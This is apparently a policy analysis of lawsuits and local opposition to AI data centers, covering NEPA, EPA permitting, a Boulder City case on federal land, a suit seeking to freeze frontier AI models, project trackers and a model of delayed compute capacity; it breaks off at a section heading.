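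Even developers with wealthy backers may stop fighting, as QTS and Compass did when they gave up the Digital Gateway. In October 2026, Amazon dropped a plan for data centers on a former university campus in Loudoun after residents and elected officials fought it (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). Opponents can also find free or inexpensive lawyers. In Lowell, a nonprofit and a Yale Law School clinic helped residents win an order against a company that had just secured an exemption from the city.

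The argument that legal costs push local governments to settle seems right for small townships but much weaker for large counties. The Loudoun suits should test it better than Saline Township did, because Loudoun County can afford to defend itself and the sums at stake are large enough to give it a reason to settle.

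## Federal efforts to speed construction, and a Nevada case that tested them

A county board can refuse a data center, and a state court can make a city redo its environmental study, without federal involvement. The federal government controls fewer approvals, mainly those for building on federal land, filling wetlands and emitting air pollution, though states mostly carry out the air pollution rules. The Trump administration has tried to speed up all of these approvals. One attempt, on public land near Boulder City, Nevada, failed within about four months when a tribunal in the Interior Department ruled against it.

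### When federal environmental review applies

NEPA covers only what federal agencies do, and since 2023 it has excluded projects over which an agency lacks "substantial Federal control and responsibility". Many data centers on private land need no federal wetland permit and take too little federal money to fall under NEPA. Air permits don't trigger NEPA review either, because a 1974 law exempts actions under the Clean Air Act. The main claims over xAI's turbines, the Digital Gateway and Pine Island therefore did not involve NEPA.

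Even where the Act applies, an agency can avoid writing a study by using a categorical exclusion, which covers a type of action that the agency has already decided normally does little harm. Otherwise it writes an environmental assessment, normally within a year, or a full environmental impact statement, normally within two.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court made these studies harder to challenge in court. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal railroad regulator approved it after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval because the regulator had not fully examined the extra drilling the railroad would encourage or the refining of the oil at its destination. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without a dissent.

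Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion told judges to accept an agency's choices about the scope and detail of a study if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". An agency does not have to study the effects of a separate project, even one it can foresee. Kavanaugh added that a gap in a study does not necessarily justify canceling the approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently. Three justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason: the regulator had no power to reject the railroad over what other companies did with the oil.

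After *Seven County*, a federal agency that approves a power line across public land to a private data center can probably leave the data center's own pollution out of its environmental study by treating the data center as a separate project. Even if the study is inadequate, the power line may keep its approval while the agency corrects it. This limit on remedies may hurt opponents more than the narrower study, because they usually need to halt the project more than they need a better document.

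State courts don't have to follow *Seven County* when they interpret state statutes. Minnesota's Court of Appeals ruled against Faribault a year after that decision, partly over the combined effects of separate developments.

### The executive order of July 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on July 23, 2025. It concerns large AI data centers, generally those that need more than 100 MW of new power, and the power plants and transmission lines that serve them. Batt quotes its aim of speeding up construction "by easing Federal regulatory burdens". Trump gave federal agencies three main kinds of instruction:

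- **Exemptions.** They should find or create categorical exclusions for these projects, and presume that federal money does not bring a project under NEPA if it covers less than half the cost.
- **Land.** The Interior, Energy and Defense departments should offer sites.
- **Permits.** The EPA should revise its air, water and waste rules, and the Army should consider a general wetland permit for data centers, so that fewer projects need their own.

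An executive order cannot override a statute or a binding regulation, as Batt points out, so the agencies still have to comply with NEPA and the Clean Air Act. Opponents usually can't sue over a president's instruction to his officials, so they have to wait until an agency approves something or issues a rule.

In February 2026 the Interior Department overhauled its own NEPA rules, giving developers more scope to prepare environmental documents themselves, according to Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026), an alert from a law firm that advises energy companies. An agency that adopts a developer's study remains responsible for it, and opponents can still challenge it.

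### Building before the air permit arrives

The EPA's most important proposal would let developers start building the parts of a site that don't pollute while they wait for an air permit. The agency has long applied the ban on "actual construction" without a PSD permit to foundations and other structures that emit nothing. In September 2025 it announced that it would change the rule, and gave a concrete pad as an example of what companies could start on.

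The permit for xAI's permanent plant in Southaven took about six and a half months. If a developer could put up the buildings of a 500 MW data center during a wait that long, the data center might open that much sooner and gain up to 271 megawatt-years of computing. The gain would be smaller if turbines or grid equipment, rather than buildings, were delaying the opening. The developer would still need the permit before installing the turbines.

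The change would also affect lawsuits, because neighbors could no longer treat early foundation work as a violation. The developer would already have spent a great deal on the site by the time the agency reviewed the permit. Although the developer in theory takes the risk that the agency will refuse, officials may find it awkward to refuse a power plant for a building that is nearly finished.

The EPA still listed this change as a proposed rule on October 1, 2026, and courts generally won't hear a challenge to a proposal. Once the EPA publishes a final rule, opponents have 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. They would have a reasonable argument, because the Clean Air Act bars construction of a "major emitting facility" without a permit, and a facility arguably includes its foundations. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide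 for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to the agency. The deference in *Seven County* would not help the EPA much, because it covers an agency's judgment about what to study, not its reading of the law.

Because states can set stricter rules than the EPA, a final rule would not take effect everywhere at once. Some developers would have to wait for their state to amend its implementation plan, which it might choose not to do.

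The EPA was further along with its plan to drop the federal minimum for public notice of minor permits, and was finalizing that change at the end of August. Neighbors who don't hear about a permit may miss the deadline to challenge it.

The administration may next change the rules for temporary turbines. The EPA's January 2026 rule treats trailer-mounted turbines as stationary, but Batt thought in June that the administration was trying to change the regulations the NAACP relies on. If the EPA removed these turbines from its national standard, other companies could argue that theirs were mobile and needed no permit. The change would probably not excuse xAI for the months it has already run its turbines, because courts normally apply the rules in force at the time.

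### A solar plant's review for a data center

The administration's policy on federal land had its first real test in the Eldorado Valley, a stretch of the Mojave Desert partly within Boulder City's limits. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), the Interior Department agency that manages about 245 million acres of public land, approved a small solar plant there in 2023, but the developer, Townsite Solar 2, never built it. Townsite Solar 2's parent company is Skylar Capital Management, a Houston hedge fund manager, according to The Nevada Independent's *Judge orders pause on Boulder City data center* (2026).

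In November 2025 Townsite asked BLM to change its right-of-way, the permission to use the land, so that it could build a data center instead. It was also seeking to lease city-owned land next door for a data center. BLM agreed to the change on June 26, 2026, and Townsite then withdrew its application to the city, as Solis reported in *Developer withdraws Boulder City data center, signals move to federal land* (2026). City officials had no final say over the federal parcel. E&E News' *Nevada town battles Trump admin over data center* reported that a data center there could rely on the city's infrastructure and emergency services but pay nothing into the city's budget.

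The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) held no hearing and wrote no new environmental assessment. It used a Determination of NEPA Adequacy, a checklist on which officials record that an earlier study already covers a new proposal. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work if the earlier study really does cover the proposal. BLM's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* describes the approval as consistent with Executive Order 14318. Mike Ford, who worked at the agency for 25 years, called the use of the shortcut "unprecedented in my personal experience" in Boulder City Review's *Loophole lets data center evade public's scrutiny*.

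Most of the figures in this comparison come from the *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026), which the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, and the Sierra Club filed together. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.

| | Solar plant, approved 2023 | Data center, approved 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Supplies up to 19 MW | Draws 167 MW |
| Battery storage | Up to 35 MW | 70 MW |
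| Construction time | 12 months | 18 months |
| Water for construction | 25 acre-feet | More than 560 acre-feet |
| Water in operation | 2 to 3 acre-feet a year | About 2.2 acre-feet a year |

BLM had concluded that the data center was "essentially like" the solar plant because both had the same parent company, stood on the same land, used the same roads, connected to outside infrastructure and were "industrial uses". That reasoning might also have covered other kinds of industrial projects, such as a steel mill.

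The agency had a stronger case on water. The data center would use a sealed cooling loop and, once the loop was filled, would need no more water each year than the solar plant. The appeal's estimate of water use during construction is also high, because it assumes that builders would use 500,000 gallons every day for a year. But even a tenth of that estimate would be more than twice the amount BLM had studied, and Townsite had not settled where all the water would come from.

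### The Interior Board of Land Appeals steps in

Anyone harmed by a BLM decision of this kind can appeal to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, whose administrative judges work for the Interior Department but not for BLM. Opponents can appeal to the Board before suing in federal court or, in many cases, instead of suing. The Board decides cases on behalf of the secretary of the interior, who can take a case away from it. A developer who loses before the Board can sue in federal court.

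The two environmental groups filed in late July, within the 30 days allowed, and Boulder City appealed separately after a unanimous council vote. Standing to appeal was fairly easy to establish because the Board accepts harm to a person's recreational or aesthetic use of public land and requires only a plausible claim of injury. One Sierra Club member described organizing cleanups in the valley and watching the stars from her roof. The Digital Gateway plaintiffs had to prove much more about their homes.

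On September 1, 2026, Judge David Gunter granted the groups a stay, an order that suspends a decision during an appeal. The stay stopped the project, so he dismissed the city's own request for one as moot. *Judge halts data center construction on public land* (Solis, 2026) reported that he found persuasive evidence that BLM had acted "arbitrarily or capriciously" when it decided that the two projects were "substantially the same". He noted that a solar plant adds power to the grid, while a data center draws power from it. Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land* reported that he also wrote that no BLM document had ever analyzed the environmental harms of a data center.

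The construction schedule also counted against the agency. BLM had described both projects as taking "12 to 18 months" to build, although the solar plant would have taken 12 and the data center 18. According to Beatty Wozniak, the Board thought this wording hid a 50 percent increase in construction impacts.

Gunter then weighed the harms, much as a federal judge does under *Winter*. He found that starting construction would likely cause permanent damage, which outweighed a temporary financial loss. Townsite had argued that a pause would hurt the project's reputation with the market and push the company toward abandoning it, according to Boulder City Review. That may well have been true, but any developer could make the same argument. On the other side, he counted Boulder City's possible loss of about $2.3 million a year in tax revenue.

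National AI policy did not change the outcome either. Gunter accepted that data center construction was a "matter of significant practical and economic importance", but neither BLM nor Townsite had shown that this site mattered much to the national effort. The government has a stronger argument on this point in the xAI case, because it can at least name a model that the military uses. Townsite's application cited only the country's general need for AI, and its data center was planned at 167 MW, about a third of the capacity of xAI's first 27 turbines.

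BLM lost despite the Supreme Court's ruling in *Seven County*, which probably would not have changed the outcome in a federal court either. The Court told judges to respect an agency's choices about how to study a project, but BLM had studied a different project.

### The approval falls in October

The Board combined the two appeals, put them on a faster schedule and gave BLM until September 21 to respond. *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* (Heath, 2026) reports that the Board threw out the approval in October. On December 2, *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (KSBY, 2026) still called the project disputed and said the Board had found that regulators "likely" broke environmental law. That finding came from the September stay order, so Heath's account better reflects the current state of the case. Townsite therefore appears to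 have no valid permission to build a data center on the land.

Townsite can apply again. After the stay, it said it would "conduct a comprehensive environmental review", which would fix the main defect. Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, told Boulder City Review that BLM could supplement its assessment, take comments and then "go forward regardless of local opposition". He exaggerates a little in calling the agency's discretion "near absolute", given the stay. But a new approval based on a real study of the data center would be much harder to overturn, and *Seven County* would favor the agency if opponents sued in federal court.

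Beatty Wozniak advises developers and lenders of projects on federal land to allow 12 to 24 months for an appeal of this kind. At its planned size, Townsite would lose 167 to 334 megawatt-years to a delay that long, which is small compared with the gigawatt projects elsewhere. The developer has not publicly named an AI company as its customer, so the lost capacity may not be frontier compute.

The case matters more as a precedent for other federal sites. BLM is considering more data centers on public land in Nevada, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026), and the federal government manages about 80 percent of the state. The administration also wants data centers on Energy Department and military land, where opponents would have to go to federal court because the Board has no jurisdiction there.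 On BLM land, the ruling makes it risky to rely on a study of a different kind of project. But once BLM has properly studied one data center, it can argue that the study also covers a similar one nearby, which would be easier to defend.

### What Washington leaves to states and towns

Neither the executive order nor the EPA's proposals change who decides zoning on private and city land. In November 2026, nearly 71 percent of Boulder City's voters rejected data centers on about 14,000 acres of city-owned land in the same valley. BLM cannot reverse that vote, which does not bind the agency. State environmental review is also separate from federal policy, so a categorical exclusion under NEPA would not have helped Ryan Companies in Pine Island.

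Federal land is the main exception, because local zoning generally doesn't apply to a project that a federal agency authorizes there, though state environmental law still can. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court held that California could require an environmental permit for a mine in a national forest, even assuming that the state could not dictate how the land was used. Nevada could likewise enforce air and water rules against a data center on BLM land, but a flat ban might not hold up in court. That limit may soon matter, because a legislative committee agreed in August to draft a bill that would consider a statewide pause. The state also controls its own tax breaks, and Governor Joe Lombardo said that Townsite could not transfer its solar plant's tax break to the data center.

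Congress could override local zoning on private land. It did so in part for cell towers in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which requires local governments to decide on applications within a reasonable time and forbids them to refuse a tower over the environmental effects of its radio emissions. It went further for interstate gas pipelines, letting companies with a federal certificate take private land for fair payment. A law for data centers could set a deadline for zoning votes, limit the grounds for refusal or give a federal agency the final decision.

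Congress has passed no such law, and the best-known permitting bill, the SPEED Act, would not do any of this. The House passed it in December 2025 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would amend NEPA to shorten the deadline for many lawsuits to 150 days and limit judges' power to stop a project over a faulty study. That would help a developer in Townsite's position if opponents sued in federal court, but it would not help a developer facing a county board.

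The White House has also been cautious about overriding local control. In a December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override many of them but keep state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

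## What plaintiffs ask for and what they win

The Nevada approval was overturned because officials had relied on the wrong study, and most successful suits against data centers have depended on a similar mistake. The table compares the main challenges that residents, civil rights groups and environmental organizations had brought to a ruling or settlement by early December 2026.

| Site | Law used | Defect found | Stage | Order | Delay so far | Capacity | Can it be cured? |
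|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southaven (xAI) | Clean Air Act | None yet; main defense rejected | Running | None | None | 495 MW (first 27 turbines) | Yes, with permits and controls |
| Digital Gateway | Virginia notice law | Late advertisements, missing drafts | Not started | Rezonings voided | Abandoned | 1,700 MW planned | Yes, by a new vote |
| Pine Island | Minnesota review law | None; settled first | Weeks before start | Work halted | 5 months | 225–270 MW at first | Yes, by a new review |
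| Faribault | Minnesota review law | Too little evidence | Not started | City must decide again | Not known | Not given | Yes, with more evidence |
| Lakeville | Minnesota review law | None | No data center proposed | Suit dismissed | None | Not given | – |
| Cerrillos (Google) | Chilean assessment law | Effect of wells poorly studied | Not started | Permit partly annulled | 32 months | Not given | Yes, by a redesign |
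| Saline Township | Zoning and open meetings law | None | Equipment ordered | Neighbor kept out of the case | None | 1,400 MW | – |
| Lowell | Massachusetts air permit rules | None yet | Expanding a running site | Four generators on hold | Not known | Backup power only | Probably |
| Boulder City | NEPA | Relied on a solar plant's study | Not started | Approval thrown out | 3 months | 167 MW | Yes, by a new study |

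The Cerrillos delay lasted from the 2024 ruling until October 2026, when Chile decided that Google's new plan did not need an assessment. The Boulder City delay began with the September stay. The developers might have lost some of that time anyway.

### Procedure, timing and politics

Challengers won a final ruling in four of these cases: Digital Gateway, Faribault, Cerrillos and Boulder City. In each case, a public body had mishandled an advertisement or a study. No judge decided that a data center's pollution, noise or water use was itself unlawful. Harm mainly helped challengers establish standing and obtain interim orders. In Virginia, Jose Medina's polo horses helped give him standing, but the challengers won because of mishandled newspaper advertisements.

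A procedural error is easier to prove than harm. The date of an advertisement is hard to dispute, while proving harm takes experts, computer models and months of argument over both. The pattern may also look stronger than it is, because lawyers choose the errors they can prove and suits about harm take longer to finish. The NAACP's case and the class action over noise in Lowell are still open.

Timing matters almost as much. Every order that stopped a whole project came before construction, and the Lowell order covered only equipment that Markley had not yet installed. Stopping a project before construction delays the developer and costs it money, but shutting down a running site also hurts its customers, and judges weigh that. The evidence on this point is thin, because Southaven is the only case in the table in which plaintiffs want a court to shut down a running plant, and their request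 is still undecided.

All the defects that judges found can be corrected, so the effect of a ruling depends on whether officials still want the project. After they lost, Google and Townsite could count on support from national governments, but the Digital Gateway's developers could not expect the same from the new county board.

*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), written for the climate company Carbon Direct, describes another example in Warrenton, Virginia. The town council approved an Amazon data center 4–3 in February 2023, and in November 2024 voters removed all four members who had supported it. The new council reversed the approval. A Virginia court later ruled the permit illegal, and by then the council had no interest in repairing it.

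Opponents can also win through politics alone. In Peculiar, Missouri, the board of aldermen voted 6–0 in April 2024 to rezone land for a $1.5 billion project. Six months later, it unanimously removed data centers from its zoning code. Gutierrez attributes the reversal to anger over a nondisclosure agreement and mentions no court order.

### How often environmental review suits succeed

The best figures on how often plaintiffs win come from federal cases about other kinds of projects. In *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting, reviewed 387 federal appeals over NEPA from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them. The appeals ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency published its environmental review.

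Those odds are only a rough guide for data centers. The study left out cases that ended in a trial court, including settlements, and most data center suits rely on state or local law. The Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision has probably made the federal odds worse since then.

MCEA's record in Minnesota is a small but fairly unbiased sample, because it includes every case the group filed, not just those that made the news. MCEA won or got a good settlement in two of its four finished cases. That 50 percent rate is much better than 20 percent, but one different result would change it to 25 or 75 percent. Batt describes the results of environmental cases against data centers in Ireland, California, Massachusetts and other places as mixed.

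The data center cases have also been quicker. Measured from the disputed approval to the ruling, settlement or withdrawal that ended the dispute, they took:

- about 4 months in Boulder City
- 10 months in Faribault
- 13 months in Pine Island
- 31 months for the Digital Gateway
- 48 months in Cerrillos

Only Cerrillos lasted close to the federal average of about 50 months. But most suits against data centers began after mid-2025, so only the fast ones can have finished by now. The average length of finished data center suits will rise as the slower ones end.

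### What the plaintiffs want

The NAACP wants xAI to get permits and install pollution controls. MCEA wants proper studies and better state rules. The Digital Gateway's neighbors wanted no data centers beside their homes or the battlefield. None of these aims requires AI to develop more slowly.

The wider opposition looks similar. Gutierrez studied 46 AI data centers that opponents had stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026, and sorted the objections into five groups:

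- strain on water, the grid, roads and emergency services
- loss of farmland and rural character
- public health
- electricity prices and reliability
- secrecy about who is building and what they need

Secrecy was the most consistent complaint. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* found that opponents had mostly local motives, such as utility bills, noise and property values.

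This evidence could understate how many opponents object to AI itself. A zoning board can act on noise and traffic but not on the risks of a future AI model, so a resident who fears AI has a better chance of success by objecting to noise. Gutierrez acknowledges that local opposition also draws on "broader existential questions about the role and use of AI in society". In *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026), Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, says that both the left and the right now have arguments against AI as well as against data centers. Still, no case in the table has an objection to AI as its legal basis.

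Where plaintiffs live may limit what they can realistically ask for. Only four of the 46 projects in Gutierrez's study were in places with enough people of color to meet the EPA's threshold for environmental justice concerns, and only two were in places with enough low-income residents to meet it. The places that stop data centers have a median household income of about $82,000, close to the national average. If poorer communities seldom keep a project out, a suit for pollution controls may be the most useful one they can bring.

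### Why aims matter in a settlement

Most lawsuits that don't fail early end in a settlement, which depends on what the plaintiff would accept. A company can meet a demand for cleaner turbines by buying equipment, or a demand for a better study by paying for one, as Google and Ryan Companies agreed to do in Pine Island. Both cost much less than a long delay, so a plaintiff with a good case and a modest aim has a lot of bargaining power.

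A neighbor who wants no data center at all is harder to satisfy. The developer can offer trees, noise limits or money, but the buildings would still be there. The Digital Gateway dispute lasted until the developers gave up, partly because neither side could offer much that the other wanted.

Someone who wants to slow AI would have to refuse almost any offer, because every settlement of this kind lets the company go ahead. But that person is rarely the client, and American legal ethics rules let the client decide whether to settle even if someone else pays the lawyer. A donor who funds a neighborhood's suit in the hope of delaying a frontier model therefore can't stop the neighbors from settling for a quieter cooling system.

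### The suit to stop frontier development

Unlike the environmental suits, one recent case seeks to freeze new AI models. On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. One paragraph of their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) reads, in full, "Defendants must be stopped."

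The four groups want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from conducting or directing on its own research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Much of their evidence comes from the companies. The complaint cites the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes very badly, and a warning in the company's stock filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

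The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. The complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Environmental plaintiffs can usually point to a particular permit or notice that the law required, but no statute so clearly forbids training a more capable model. The four groups therefore have to persuade a judge that existing law covers it.

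Standing is also harder to establish than it is for a homeowner half a mile from a gas turbine. A private plaintiff under the California law must have lost money or property. An organization may be able to meet that test with staff time it spent countering the practice, since the state's supreme court accepted a similar claim by a doctors' association in 2023.

A win would also have different effects in the two kinds of suit. An order against xAI's turbines would cut the power at one site, but xAI could still train the same model elsewhere. An order in the San Francisco case would limit what the five developers could create at any data center, without shutting any down. As of November 13, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded.

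### Should people who want AI slowed use environmental law?

One argument for suing AI data centers is that the laws already exist, so plaintiffs can sue over a missing air permit without persuading a legislature that AI is dangerous. Nearby residents can have standing to sue, and judges have stopped work on some projects. Frontier data centers are also good targets because they are too large to hide and need many approvals.

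Batt, a lawyer at Tech Justice Law, comes close to this position. She wrote after the Pine Island order that lawsuits "may be a viable tactic for blocking projects", although she was writing about environmental harm. Adam McKay, the film director, and Philip Eubanks, who heads the Climate Emergency Fund, want donors to back local groups that fight data centers. The fund has put half its money toward such groups, according to BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*. The fund's cause is the climate, so slower AI may be a side effect for its donors.

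In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centers, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. He wanted a political decision covering the whole country, which a lawsuit over a county's newspaper notice cannot produce.

The main argument against the strategy is that courts tailor the remedy to the legal violation. An order to redo a study or obtain a missing permit doesn't restrict what the company trains. Even for environmental aims, MCEA's Luke Norquist still wants statewide rules, despite the group's wins in individual cities.

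The lawyers behind the San Francisco suit challenged AI development directly. One of them, Tyler Whitmer, works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. This approach avoids the problem of a plaintiff who settles for something else, but the lawyers may also support environmental suits.

Campaigners who openly use neighbors' cases to slow AI could also weaken those cases. A developer would quote the campaign's statements when the judge weighed the public interest. The Justice Department already argues that citizen suits let private groups take over the government's job. Some residents who dislike the noise may like AI, or want nothing to do with a campaign against it. And a campaigner who hopes a dispute never settles benefits if the neighbors' problem isn't solved.

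Environmental suits look like an unreliable way to slow AI, because the plaintiffs would often accept a cleaner or quieter data center. They are a better fit where residents want no data center on any terms. Even then, the campaigner gets a delay at one site, and the developer can look for another.

### Counting blocked and delayed projects

The most quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, whose *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. That is about 83 percent of the total for all of 2025, which was $156 billion according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.

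The figures fell to 45 projects and $68 billion in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Two other trackers cover the third quarter: Heatmap's, in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), and that of Relae (formerly Carbon Direct), reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Tracker | Period | Projects | Value | What it counts |
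|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Not given | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Not given | $130 billion | Canceled |
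| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled |

Heatmap's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's, although both count cancellations after local opposition. Relae's earlier study covered only projects that were at least 100 MW or that developers described as serving AI, which may explain part of the gap. A few very large projects that appear on only one list could explain the rest.

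Data Center Watch's totals are hard to interpret because they combine blocked and delayed projects, but its first report separated the two. Of the $64 billion in projects it found, $18 billion (28 percent) was blocked and $46 billion was delayed. The blocked share may be higher now, since Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were canceled.

The dollar values also come mostly from announcements, which developers make before they have power, tenants or financing. Some of those plans would have failed without any opposition. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate found that up to 11 GW of capacity due that year had been announced but showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, disputes the broadest claims of delay but agrees that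 some projects are late or canceled.

Other gaps lower the totals. Heatmap says only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. The trackers also can't count data centers that are never proposed because a local ban is already in place. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 without having received a specific proposal, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

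Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, which Fortune (2026) calls an AI security consultancy. This doesn't obviously bias its count in one direction. An AI company might want to portray opposition as a threat to the country's progress, but it also sells the full report, and developers are more likely to pay for a warning about a growing risk. Outsiders can't check the project list without buying it, and Heatmap's figures also come from a paid service. Gutierrez's study is easier to check because its appendix gives sources for the 46 projects.

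None of the totals measures how much lawsuits contributed. Relae's 16 cancellations in the third quarter consisted of seven formal denials, four zoning bans and five withdrawals by developers, with no category for courts. In the study of 46 projects, 20 developers withdrew before a vote, and another 14 projects had stalled for several reasons, one of which was court orders. Lawsuits therefore seem to account directly for a small share of stopped projects.

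But sorting projects by how they ended can hide a lawsuit's effect. The Digital Gateway ended when two companies withdrew, so a tracker could reasonably count it as a withdrawal even though a court had voided the zoning. Sorting can also overstate a lawsuit's effect. Gutierrez lists Warrenton as stalled by a court order, although voters had already replaced the council members who approved it. Vila told Rogelberg that more of these fights may move to court, which would make the missing category a bigger problem.

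## Whether stopped sites slow the growth of frontier compute

Stopping a data center removes a fixed amount of computing from a growing industry, so the same stoppage matters less each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's data center capacity at 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW two years later. A new 0.5 GW site would have more than tripled OpenAI's capacity at the earlier date and added about a quarter at the later one. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the industry's size from satellite images, permits and company disclosures.

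### How much computing there is

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW to run at once, including cooling and other equipment. That is close to New York State's peak demand. Actual use was lower because some chips had not yet been installed and few run at full power all the time.

Epoch AI also tracks 99 large AI data centers individually. Their computers can draw 15.7 GW, and the sites as a whole can draw 20.4 GW. The five largest sites account for 28 percent of the 15.7 GW. The table gives their computing power as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit.

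| Site | Power for computers | H100 equivalents | Owner | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | xAI | xAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | Microsoft | Not given |

The growth rate of frontier compute depends on the measure. The power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year as of 2025 (Epoch AI, *AI energy use*). The record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024 (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). The world's total AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*). Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt.

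Much more computing capacity is planned. Outside forecasters expect Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. The largest upcoming site Epoch AI has identified is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, whose water records an environmental group sued to get. Epoch expects the campus's computers to draw about 2,263 MW by the second quarter of 2028.

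The share of planned capacity under construction is harder to determine. Sightline Climate, which found no sign of construction for up to 11 GW of 2026 capacity, warned in February that as many as half of the world's projects due that year could be late. A typical data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, Axios noted, so some of that capacity could still have opened on time if the work had sped up sharply.

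### What holds construction back

Besides permits, a data center needs chips, electricity, a building and money. Analysts disagree about which is scarcest.

Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, expects shortages of memory and processors to be the main limit on compute growth by 2030, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views. He thinks the United States can add 20 GW of power a year, partly with gas plants, and says that "scaling power in the US will not be a problem". Sightline, by contrast, blamed the delays it expected in 2026 on limited electricity, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition.

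The Information reported from a panel with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda that capital, not compute, was becoming the main bottleneck. All three companies rent out computing power and are much smaller than Google or Amazon, so this may be truer of them than of the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in August, after finding nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion.

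None of these analysts puts permits first, though Epoch lists them with a large power connection and equipment as things that make a ready site valuable. Morgan Stanley has assessed one such political obstacle in Texas, Governor Abbott's order to audit data centers waiting to connect to the grid. The state had more than 474 GW of pending requests, about 90 percent of them tied to data centers. The bank expected the audit to disrupt timing in the short term rather than cause a collapse, Fortune (2026) reported. The data center requests total about 14 times the power needed for every AI chip sold through 2025, so developers will probably never build most of the projects.

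On this evidence, permits mattered less than chips and power equipment in 2026. But these limits interact, so a developer that wins its permit case six months sooner gains nothing if its transformers are a year from delivery. The effect of a court order that stops a site also depends on what is scarcest. If chips are, the company can send them to another site and total computing barely changes, but if sites with power and permits are, the chips sit unused in a warehouse.

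### A model of late capacity

Suppose planned capacity doubles every T months, and a share s of it always arrives d months late, with nothing built in its place. On any given day, the part that arrives on time makes up 1 − s of the plan. The late part is only as large as the plan called for d months earlier, which is smaller by a factor of 2^(−d/T). Adding the two parts gives:

capacity as a share of the plan = 1 − s(1 − 2^(−d/T))

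The industry's lag behind its plan equals the number of doublings needed to catch up multiplied by the doubling time, T. If capacity doubles every 12 months and a tenth of it arrives a year late, the industry has 95 percent of the capacity it planned and is about 27 days behind. If half of it arrives two years late, the industry has 62.5 percent and is about eight months behind.

The lag in this model is never longer than s times d, and it stops growing once the first late sites open. After that, total capacity doubles as quickly as before but stays a fixed time behind the plan. To keep slowing the growth of compute, opponents would have to stop a larger share of projects each year or delay them for longer.

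Replacement shortens the lag. If developers build a fraction r of the delayed capacity on time elsewhere, s falls to s(1 − r).

### Estimates from the November sell-off

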